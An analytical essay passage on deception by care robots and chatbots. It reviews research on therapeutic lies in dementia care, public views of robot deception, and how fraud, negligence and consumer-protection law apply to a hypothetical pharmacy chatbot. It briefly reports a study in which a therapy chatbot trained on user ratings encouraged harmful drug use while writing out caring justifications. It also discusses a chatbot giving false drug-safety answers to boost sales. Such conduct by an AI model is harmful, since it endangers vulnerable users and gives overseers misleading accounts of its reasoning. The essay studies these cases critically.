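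In *The use of deception in dementia-care robots*, Cox, Cheong and Ooi (2023) ask whether robots should tell therapeutic lies too. A robot would have to judge how far a person's dementia had progressed, since carers often help people in the early stages to keep track of reality and use lies only later. It would also need to invent new lies when the old ones stopped working. Cox and colleagues are unsure whether people would accept a robot with that much freedom. They add that some deception in care homes happens because staff are short of time. It would be odd for a robot meant to relieve that shortage to copy those lies.

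*Robot lies in health care* (Matthias, 2015) sets four conditions for permissible deception by a robot. As Cox and colleagues summarise them, the deception must serve the patient's best interests, increase her autonomy, cause no harm and be transparent. Telling a widow with dementia "Your husband will be home soon" might meet the first and third conditions, but it is hard to see how it increases her autonomy. Transparency is also a problem, since a lie that she recognises will not comfort her. A care home could discuss such lies with her family, or ask her in the early stages of dementia what she would want later.

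Good intentions are also harder to verify in a machine. When Williams and colleagues let their therapy chatbot write out its reasoning, it almost always justified encouraging harmful behaviour by appealing to the user's well-being. Training had apparently favoured this encouragement, and the chatbot produced the caring explanation along with it. So a chatbot's written concern for a patient is poor evidence that lying to her is in her interests.

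None of these defences applies to the pharmacy's false answer. The answer might reassure the customer, but it could also put her in hospital, and a true answer would cause her little distress. Her dementia makes the false answer worse, because she is less likely to notice the danger or remember to ask a pharmacist.

### Which robot lies do people accept?

Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, tested public opinion with three stories based on Danaher's categories. Each of their 498 participants read one:

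- Maria has late-stage Alzheimer's disease and asks a robot when her husband will be home. The robot knows that he died three years ago, but says he will be home soon.
- Alex rents a holiday house where a robot does the cleaning. Alex doesn't know that it is also recording video.
- A robot in a shop helps Anita carry a couch and says it will be "really sore tomorrow", although it has no feelings. Anita tells it to stop and asks another worker to help.

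| Robot's behaviour | Average approval (-100 to 100) | Average deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Participants who said nobody else was deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting falsehood to Maria | 22.7 | 62.4 | 78.6% |
| Hidden filming of Alex | -74.6 | 78.3 | 19.9% |
| Feigned soreness in front of Anita | -39.3 | 60.4 | 75.3% |

Participants considered the falsehood to Maria about as deceptive as the feigned soreness, but on average they approved of the first and disapproved of the second. This is some of the best evidence that people can call a machine's behaviour deceptive without condemning it. Most participants who read about Maria could think of a justification, usually preventing harm or sparing her feelings, and only 10 of the 169 said nothing could justify the lie. Opinions still varied widely, and the average rating of 22.7 was far from full approval.

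The results do not show that Maria's dementia made the lie acceptable, because the stories also differed in what the robot was deceptive about and why. The robot lied to Maria to spare her pain, whereas the other story gave no reason for filming Alex. Maria's story also made lying look unusually reasonable, because she would probably ask again if the robot ignored her and the robot could not consult her doctor every time. The story did not mention that the robot could change the subject.

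A better test would keep Maria and the falsehood the same and change only the motive, so that the robot lies either to spare her distress or to stop her from cancelling its rental. If people accepted the kind lie but not the profitable one, Maria's illness alone would not explain why they excused the robot. The pharmacy's sales instructions would then look worse when the customer was confused, because following them would mean exploiting the condition that makes comforting lies seem excusable. A second experiment could keep the motive and falsehood the same and vary whether the listener has dementia.

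### Who is accountable?

Only 20% of the participants who read about the hidden camera said that nobody besides the robot was deceptive. Most named the owner or manager of the house, and 16 named the robot's programmer or creator. In Maria's case, 36 named a programmer or developer, but most participants named nobody besides the robot. Rosero and colleagues asked who else had been deceptive, not who was to blame, so a participant could think that only the robot deceived Maria and still hold its manufacturer responsible.

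The Sharkeys reject the idea that a robot could be responsible. They hold that developers, programmers and sellers share responsibility for a harmful deception if they should have foreseen it, even if they never intended it. A company may make a robot pet only to amuse children, but it can predict that some will think the pet is alive. Marketing can make this more likely. The Sharkeys mention a toy robot called Cozmo, which sellers described as having "real emotions".

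A listener's vulnerability affects accountability most by changing what a company should foresee. A company that sells a chatbot to software engineers might reasonably expect them to check its answers, but a pharmacy that offers one knows that many of its customers are old, ill or worried, so it should expect some of them to rely on a confident answer.

More people can also be accountable when the listener is vulnerable. In the studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed, staff and researchers sometimes encouraged the false impression. One staff member told a patient that Paro liked him. In another study, somebody asked a person with dementia to look after "this baby", meaning a robot. The manufacturer made the robot resemble a baby, but the person who introduced it as one said something false. A relative who sets up a chatbot for someone with dementia and says it is a doctor has some responsibility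 too.

That does not excuse the company, because relatives often rely on what it tells them about its product and cannot inspect the model's training. Targeting can also make their own tests unreliable. A daughter who tries out a chatbot before giving it to her father may get excellent answers because she is not the kind of user it misleads. A company that trains its model on users' ratings can check whether the model treats some groups of users differently, and should do so before vulnerable people rely on it.

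The Sharkeys go further and suggest prohibiting robots by default in sensitive settings, including the care of babies, young children and vulnerable older people, unless the manufacturer can show that they benefit well-being. They compare this to the evidence that drug companies must provide. They admit that some of the risks they mention are speculative, because researchers could not ethically leave children with only robots for company. There is better evidence that children become attached to robots. In one study they cite, toddlers at a day-care centre bonded with a robot over five months. A company could exploit such a bond to sell things.

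A default ban would also withhold possible benefits to prevent uncertain harms. Many of the studies in Wang and colleagues' review reported that robots improved people's mood or eased loneliness, although only nine measured the changes and several of the improvements were not statistically significant. The case for demanding evidence first is stronger for a chatbot that advises on medicines, because a wrong answer can cause immediate physical harm.

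### Telling someone that "it lied to you"

People who work in dementia care already choose their words for falsehoods carefully. The Mental Health Foundation used the terms "untruths" and "different realities" in its inquiry. When Murray and colleagues sought ethical approval for their study, most of the difficulties came from the word "lie" rather than from what they planned to do. They considered "white lie" and "fiblet", but decided that these softer words might themselves be deceptive.

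The choice of word also seems to affect what people will accept. In Casey, Lynch and colleagues' *To Lie or Not to Lie* (2020), 14 people with memory problems and 18 carers discussed lying in focus groups. All rejected deliberate lying meant to deceive, but they accepted a "good lie" or "white lie" in some circumstances. A white lie is normally deliberate and meant to deceive too. They may have been distinguishing selfish motives from kind ones, or the softer name may have made the same act easier to accept.

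Saying "it lied to you" can help a person who blames herself for being misled by a chatbot. Someone who followed a chatbot's advice during a crisis may feel stupid afterwards, and hearing that it lied assures her that the fault was not hers. The word "lied" is also a clear warning. A child who hears that a chatbot lies may be less likely to trust its next answer, whereas "it made an error" might sound like a slip that won't happen again.

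"Error" also understates the company's responsibility if it could have predicted the harm. When the therapy chatbot encouraged a user to take drugs because he seemed dependent on the chatbot, that was not a random mistake. Hearing it called one could make him feel that nobody takes the harm seriously.

But "it lied to you" also suggests that the chatbot knew the truth and wanted the listener to believe something else. Most adults can probably take this loosely, but somebody with delusions about the chatbot may not. Suppose a man believes that a chatbot is conscious and has chosen him for a secret mission. Telling him that it lied might make him doubt the mission, but it could also seem to confirm that the chatbot has plans and hides them. He might conclude that it is testing him, or that somebody has forced it to lie. "It made an error" is safer here, though it can still suggest a conscious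 chatbot, since people make errors too.

If a young child thinks of a chatbot as a friend, hearing that "it lied" may hurt her as a friend's betrayal would, while hearing that "it made a mistake" may lead her to forgive it and keep trusting it. She would not learn from either sentence what she most needs to know, which is that the chatbot can give a false answer in the same friendly voice as a true one.

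Explaining that the chatbot is only a program may not be enough either. The Sharkeys doubt that a robot could stop people from becoming attached to it by constantly reminding them that it is a machine. Partial deception supports that doubt, because people can respond emotionally to something they know is a machine. Still, an accurate explanation doesn't add a false belief about the chatbot's motives.

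Often the best option is to say what happened and whose job it was to prevent it: "That answer was wrong. The company should have stopped it, and it wasn't your fault." This offers the same reassurance as saying the chatbot lied, without implying that it has a mind. If the person says "it lied to me", there is usually no need to correct them. A counsellor who begins by disputing the word may seem to be defending the chatbot. The exception is someone whose use of the word is part of a delusion, and even then the counsellor can ask what the person thinks the chatbot wanted before deciding how to respond.

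A pharmacist who discovers the false answer should first ring the customer, tell her not to take the two medicines together, and find out what she has already taken. The pharmacist could start with "The computer gave you the wrong advice, and I'm ringing to put it right", which is true in all three versions of the case and makes clear whom she should listen to now. "The chatbot lied to you" would be a poor way to start, because she may not remember the conversation and could become frightened of whatever lied to her.

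If she asks whether anything has gone wrong, the pharmacist could say, "No, we're just changing your tablets." That would probably calm her, but it would also hide the pharmacy's failure, so it is hard to defend as a lie told for her benefit. The pharmacist can leave out details that would only distress her and ring the relative or carer who helps with her medicines. In version C, the pharmacist should tell that person that the chatbot had the warning and that the pharmacy's own instructions rewarded sales.

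## How can the law find deception without finding a liar?

Suppose the customer had already taken both medicines when the pharmacist rang, and then spent a week in hospital. Her daughter wants the pharmacy to pay. The daughter may not have to prove that the chatbot or anyone at the pharmacy lied. Some legal claims require a dishonest state of mind, others require only carelessness, and a few require neither.

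### Fraud and careless statements

Of all legal claims, fraud comes closest to an accusation of lying. The classic English authority is *Derry v Peek*, a House of Lords decision from 1889. A tramway company told investors in its prospectus that it had the right to use steam power. It still needed official consent, which its directors honestly thought was a formality, but the authorities refused. An investor sued for fraud and lost because the directors had believed what they said. Fraud requires the speaker to make a false statement knowingly, without believing it, or recklessly, not caring whether it is true.

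Fraud therefore covers more than lying on the traditional definition. Michael, who vouched for a bridge without knowing whether it was safe, did not lie, but he could have committed fraud if Gertrude relied on him and came to harm. So could one of Frankfurt's bullshitters. But somebody must have the dishonest state of mind, and when a chatbot makes the statement, it may be that nobody does. In version C of the pharmacy case, the pharmacy had the correct warning and its chatbot gave the false answer. Perhaps nobody there knew both the danger and what the chatbot was telling customers.

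English judges faced a similar problem with human agents in *Armstrong v Strain* (1952). The owner of a bungalow knew about its defects, but his agent did not and gave the buyer a false assurance. The Court of Appeal refused to find fraud by combining the owner's knowledge with the agent's words.

Negligent misrepresentation needs no dishonest mind. The best-known example involving a chatbot is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A page on the airline's own website ruled out applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund. Moffatt had to establish five things:

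1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
2. The chatbot's statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. Air Canada made the statement negligently.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
5. Moffatt lost money as a result.

Only the third concerns fault, and the fault is the airline's. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, even though the airline had provided no information about how the chatbot worked. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that should have cost C$979.48, so the damages were C$650.88.

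Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, called it "a remarkable submission", and rejected it.

The decision is a weak precedent, though. In a message to other lawyers titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. Air Canada also relied on contract terms without producing them. A company that produced its terms, or evidence that it had tested its chatbot carefully, might do better.

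### Deceptive practices in American consumer law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can act against "deceptive" business practices without proving that the business was even careless. Its policy statement sets out a three-part test for deception (FTC, 1983).

**A representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead.** No one needs to have been misled. Omissions count when they leave a false impression, so a chatbot asked about the safety of two medicines could meet this element without lying if it said only that they were popular and in stock. The FTC also treats an objective advertising claim as deceptive if the seller has no reasonable basis for it, because consumers assume the seller has one. By the same reasoning, the false answer in version A might mislead the customer both about the medicines and about whether the pharmacy had some basis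 for its answer.

**The consumer is acting reasonably in the circumstances.** A seller is not liable for every odd misunderstanding. The policy statement's example is someone who thinks all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But an interpretation can be reasonable even if most consumers don't share it. The FTC considers the overall impression, which a routine disclaimer may not correct. The makers of Listerine said that the mouthwash did not absolutely prevent colds, then promised fewer colds, and the FTC held that the first statement did not correct the second. Similarly, a notice that a pharmacy's chatbot "may contain errors" might not correct the impression left by a confident answer about drug safety.

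**The information is material.** Material information is likely to affect a consumer's choice or conduct regarding a product. The FTC treats claims that significantly involve health or safety as material. The conduct need not be a purchase. For example, one FTC complaint accused Volkswagen of giving inaccurate instructions for fitting oil filters. The pharmacy customer's decision to take both medicines together would count even if she already had them at home.

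Intention is not one of the elements, though it can be evidence for them. The FTC presumes that an interpretation is reasonable if the seller intended it, and infers that an implied claim is material if the seller meant to imply it. Like Tarsney's test, this one is based on the listener's beliefs rather than the speaker's mind. But it compares what a reasonable consumer would believe with the facts, while Tarsney's compares what a listener believes with what she would conclude after reading everything available.

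In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement on AI. Under the draft, companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort a system's outputs to serve undisclosed ideological aims. Board Stewardship's *FTC Proposes AI Accuracy Policy Under Consumer Protection Law* (2026) reports that hallucinations and technical errors would not automatically break the law. Earlier FTC cases on AI mostly concerned companies' claims about their products. The draft extends the idea of deception to model design, as Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* points out, and mainly addresses intentional steering.

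The proposal therefore gives purpose a larger role than the 1983 test does, but the purpose is still the company's. Although the pharmacy's sales instructions in version C are not ideological, they raise the same concern, because customers expect accurate advice and do not know that the pharmacy has told its chatbot to put sales first.

### Rules for vulnerable customers

A standard based on the reasonable consumer could fail to protect the people who most need it. A seller might make a claim that only a confused or desperate person would believe, then argue that no reasonable person was misled. So when a company targets children, older people or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would respond. An exaggerated claim about a cure can be deceptive when a company advertises it to dying patients, even if a healthy adult would dismiss it.

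The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has a similar rule. If a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of an identifiable group who are particularly vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, authorities judge it by its effect on the average member of that group. This rule applies only if the trader could reasonably have foreseen the distortion, but the trader need not have targeted the group.

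The Directive's usual term for the wrong is "misleading", and it allows authorities to stop a misleading practice without proof of intention or negligence. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice applied it to UPC, a Hungarian cable company that had given a subscriber the wrong end date for the period his bill covered. The court held that a single wrong answer to one customer could be a misleading commercial practice, whether or not the company had meant to mislead him. A chatbot's error in a private conversation could also qualify.

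Intention is harder to exclude from Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. It contains two relevant bans:

- **Deceptive techniques.** Nobody may supply or use an AI system that employs "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, where this leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.
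- **Exploiting vulnerability.** Nobody may supply or use a system that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, so as to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

"Purposefully" suggests intention, but both bans cover systems with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, and the Act's preamble adds that a company need not have intended the harm. One could reconcile these provisions by requiring that the company chose the technique on purpose, but not that it intended the harm. The European Commission goes further in its guidelines of February 2025, recognising that a system can pick up manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback without anyone intending this. This happened to the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users'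 ratings. The second ban does not contain "purposefully", so it may be easier to apply to a chatbot that has learned to mislead confused customers.

These rules make only a limited difference for the customer with dementia. Almost anybody would believe a pharmacy's chatbot about whether two medicines are safe together, so the answer is misleading by the ordinary standard too. Her dementia matters more if the pharmacy relies on a disclaimer, because reading "check with a pharmacist" at the start of the conversation gives little protection to a customer who has forgotten it by the end.

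### Three claims against the pharmacy

The daughter's chances depend on both the claim and the version of the case. This table applies the general principles above, and the details would vary by country or state.

| Claim | Version A: no correct information | Version B: wrong when the customer wants reassurance | Version C: warning in context, instructions reward sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Unlikely, unless someone knew the chatbot was guessing and did not care | Possible if a manager saw the pattern in tests and left the chatbot running | Possible, but the sales instructions alone do not prove that anyone knew of the false advice or disregarded the risk |
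| Negligent misrepresentation | Depends on what care the pharmacy took before letting the chatbot answer such questions | Strong if reasonable testing would have revealed the pattern | Strong, since the pharmacy had the warning and gave instructions that worked against it |
| Deceptive practice, by the FTC's 1983 test | All three elements seem present | All three elements seem present | All three elements seem present |

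The last row does not mean that the FTC would act on one wrong answer. The FTC also could not act for the daughter directly, and the federal law gives consumers no right to sue, so she would need a state consumer law or a claim such as negligent misrepresentation. For a negligent misrepresentation claim, she would have to show that her mother's reliance was reasonable, which could be hard given that the mock jurors shifted fault to victims.

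The model's internal state could matter as evidence in version C. Its written reasoning might help prove that the warning was available and that the sales instructions affected the answer. But the daughter would be using it to show how the pharmacy's system worked and how much care the pharmacy took. She would not have to prove that the model had beliefs or intended to deceive.

### What the chatbot lawsuits allege

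In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also sued the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The suit makes ten claims, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Four rely on the state's consumer protection law, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. Of the other six, two are for negligence, two for supplying a defective product, one for fraud and one for creating a public nuisance. A court could reject the fraud claim because the defendants didn't act knowingly or recklessly, and still uphold some of the others.

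The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) uses a Florida court's definition of a deceptive act, whose wording closely follows the FTC's test. Penalties of up to $10,000 per violation apply only if the violation was "willful", but under this law that includes cases where the company should have known its conduct was deceptive.

One of Florida's allegations is that OpenAI and Altman falsely represent ChatGPT as having human characteristics, through its first-person pronouns, emotive wording and similar features. On this theory, the defendants make the false representation when ChatGPT produces a sentence like "I care about you", so the state doesn't need to decide whether ChatGPT is insincere.

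Florida asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September, and Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the case as still under deliberation. On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI separately. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states also cite its models' sycophancy and imitation of emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users into depending on it. These are all allegations, as are the claims in the private lawsuits. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes the private lawsuit most like the pharmacy case, in which a pastor says that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice that led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary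 embolism.

Lawsuits against Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, likewise accuse people and companies. Kentucky sued the company and its two founders in January 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026), the state alleges that the defendants marketed the product as safe for young people while it exposed them to sexual content and self-harm material. It also alleges that some characters labelled themselves psychologists, therapists or doctors and gave minors mental health advice. No court is known to have ruled on these claims. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports settlements in five wrongful-death cases involving AI companions, but a settlement does not establish that the allegations were true.

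Character.AI's owner has since filed for bankruptcy. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) says that a multistate investigation identified "potential" violations, and warns that a buyer could reverse the company's recent restrictions on minors. In November, a coalition of 42 attorneys general opposed a plan to auction the platform and private chats from more than 21 million American accounts. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) says that over 2.1 million of those accounts were registered to minors. Even when the right company is held accountable, it may not have money left to pay, and its successor may not keep its promises.

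The FTC has moved more slowly on companion chatbots. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they assess risks to children. Such orders gather information and don't accuse anyone of breaking the law. The phrase "FTC complaint" in the title of Mills's article can mislead, because it can mean either a complaint the agency brings against a company or one an advocacy group sends to the agency.

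California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to disclose that a companion chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could be misled into thinking it is. By default, operators must also remind users they know to be minors of this at least every three hours. Someone injured by a violation can sue the operator. The law makes the operator responsible for preventing a false impression, without reference to what the chatbot intends. It would not help the pharmacy's customer, though, because it exempts bots that a business uses only for customer service.

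### Is a chatbot's answer protected speech?

Companies have another defence in the United States, where the First Amendment limits the government's power to punish speech. Character Technologies, which owns Character.AI, used it in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. In May 2025, the judge was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that early stage of the case. This left the question open, and the parties later settled. Boyd (2026), in *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?*, overstates the ruling by saying that the court rejected the defence because chatbots do not produce speech.

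Boyd thinks technology companies want the rights that come with speech without the responsibility for it. Google argued in a German case that its AI summaries merely convey what other people have written, and that users should know to double-check them. The court still held Google liable for summaries that falsely called two publishers scams, partly because the AI had generated claims that were not in its sources. Google plans to appeal. Character Technologies, by contrast, wanted its chatbot's output to have the same protection as human speech. Boyd infers that a company must either accept responsibility for its chatbot's words or give up the rights that go with them.

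The inconsistency is less clear than Boyd suggests. Character Technologies relied partly on its users' right to receive speech, and people can have a right to read something whether or not a responsible speaker produced it. Free speech is also compatible with accountability, since a newspaper has a right to publish but can still owe damages for a defamatory article.

Critics of the FTC's proposal have a stronger free-speech argument. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group, objects that the agency would decide which AI outputs are accurate enough. Fentonmiller (2026) adds in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* that the proposal does not identify a single deceived consumer, and that the Supreme Court has given full free-speech protection to video games, another kind of interactive software sold for profit. The danger is that officials could call a chatbot's answer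 about immigration or abortion "deceptive" because they disagree with it.

The pharmacy's answer is much easier to regulate. Under the Supreme Court's 1980 *Central Hudson* decision, the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. A business's false statement about the safety of drugs it sells is close to a typical example, and a pharmacist can check it without taking a political side. Answers from general chatbots are harder to classify because the companies behind them sell subscriptions, and the answers themselves may not advertise anything.

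### The legal word outside the courtroom

Under consumer law, a company's act or practice can be deceptive without a guilty mind. It does not follow that a chatbot can deceive anyone. Someone who wants to say that the model itself deceives would have to rely on a functional definition like those from biology, rather than on the FTC.

Legal meanings can also be far from ordinary ones. In Florida, a violation can be "willful" if the company merely should have known about it, which most people would call careless. That doesn't make carelessness willful in the everyday sense. Likewise, a court's finding that a pharmacy's practice is deceptive doesn't show that the word "deceptive" carries no accusation in everyday use.

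Businesses hear a moral judgement when they are accused of deception. Florida could have argued its deceptive-practices claim against OpenAI in neutral terms, but its complaint attributes the company's success to "a web of deceit" and quotes an unnamed board member on Altman's supposed lack of concern about deceiving people. The state presumably wants the public to think badly of the defendants as well as to win in court. Florida's definition of a *deceptive* practice contains no moral term, unlike its test for an *unfair* one, which includes the words "immoral" and "unethical", but a newspaper reader is unlikely to know the difference.

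If a court ruled against the pharmacy in version A, the headline "Pharmacy deceived patients, court finds" could be legally accurate and still make readers think the staff were dishonest. "Pharmacy liable for chatbot's misleading drug advice" would report the same ruling without that suggestion. If the court had found that managers knew about the false answers and left the chatbot running, the milder headline would leave out the most important finding.
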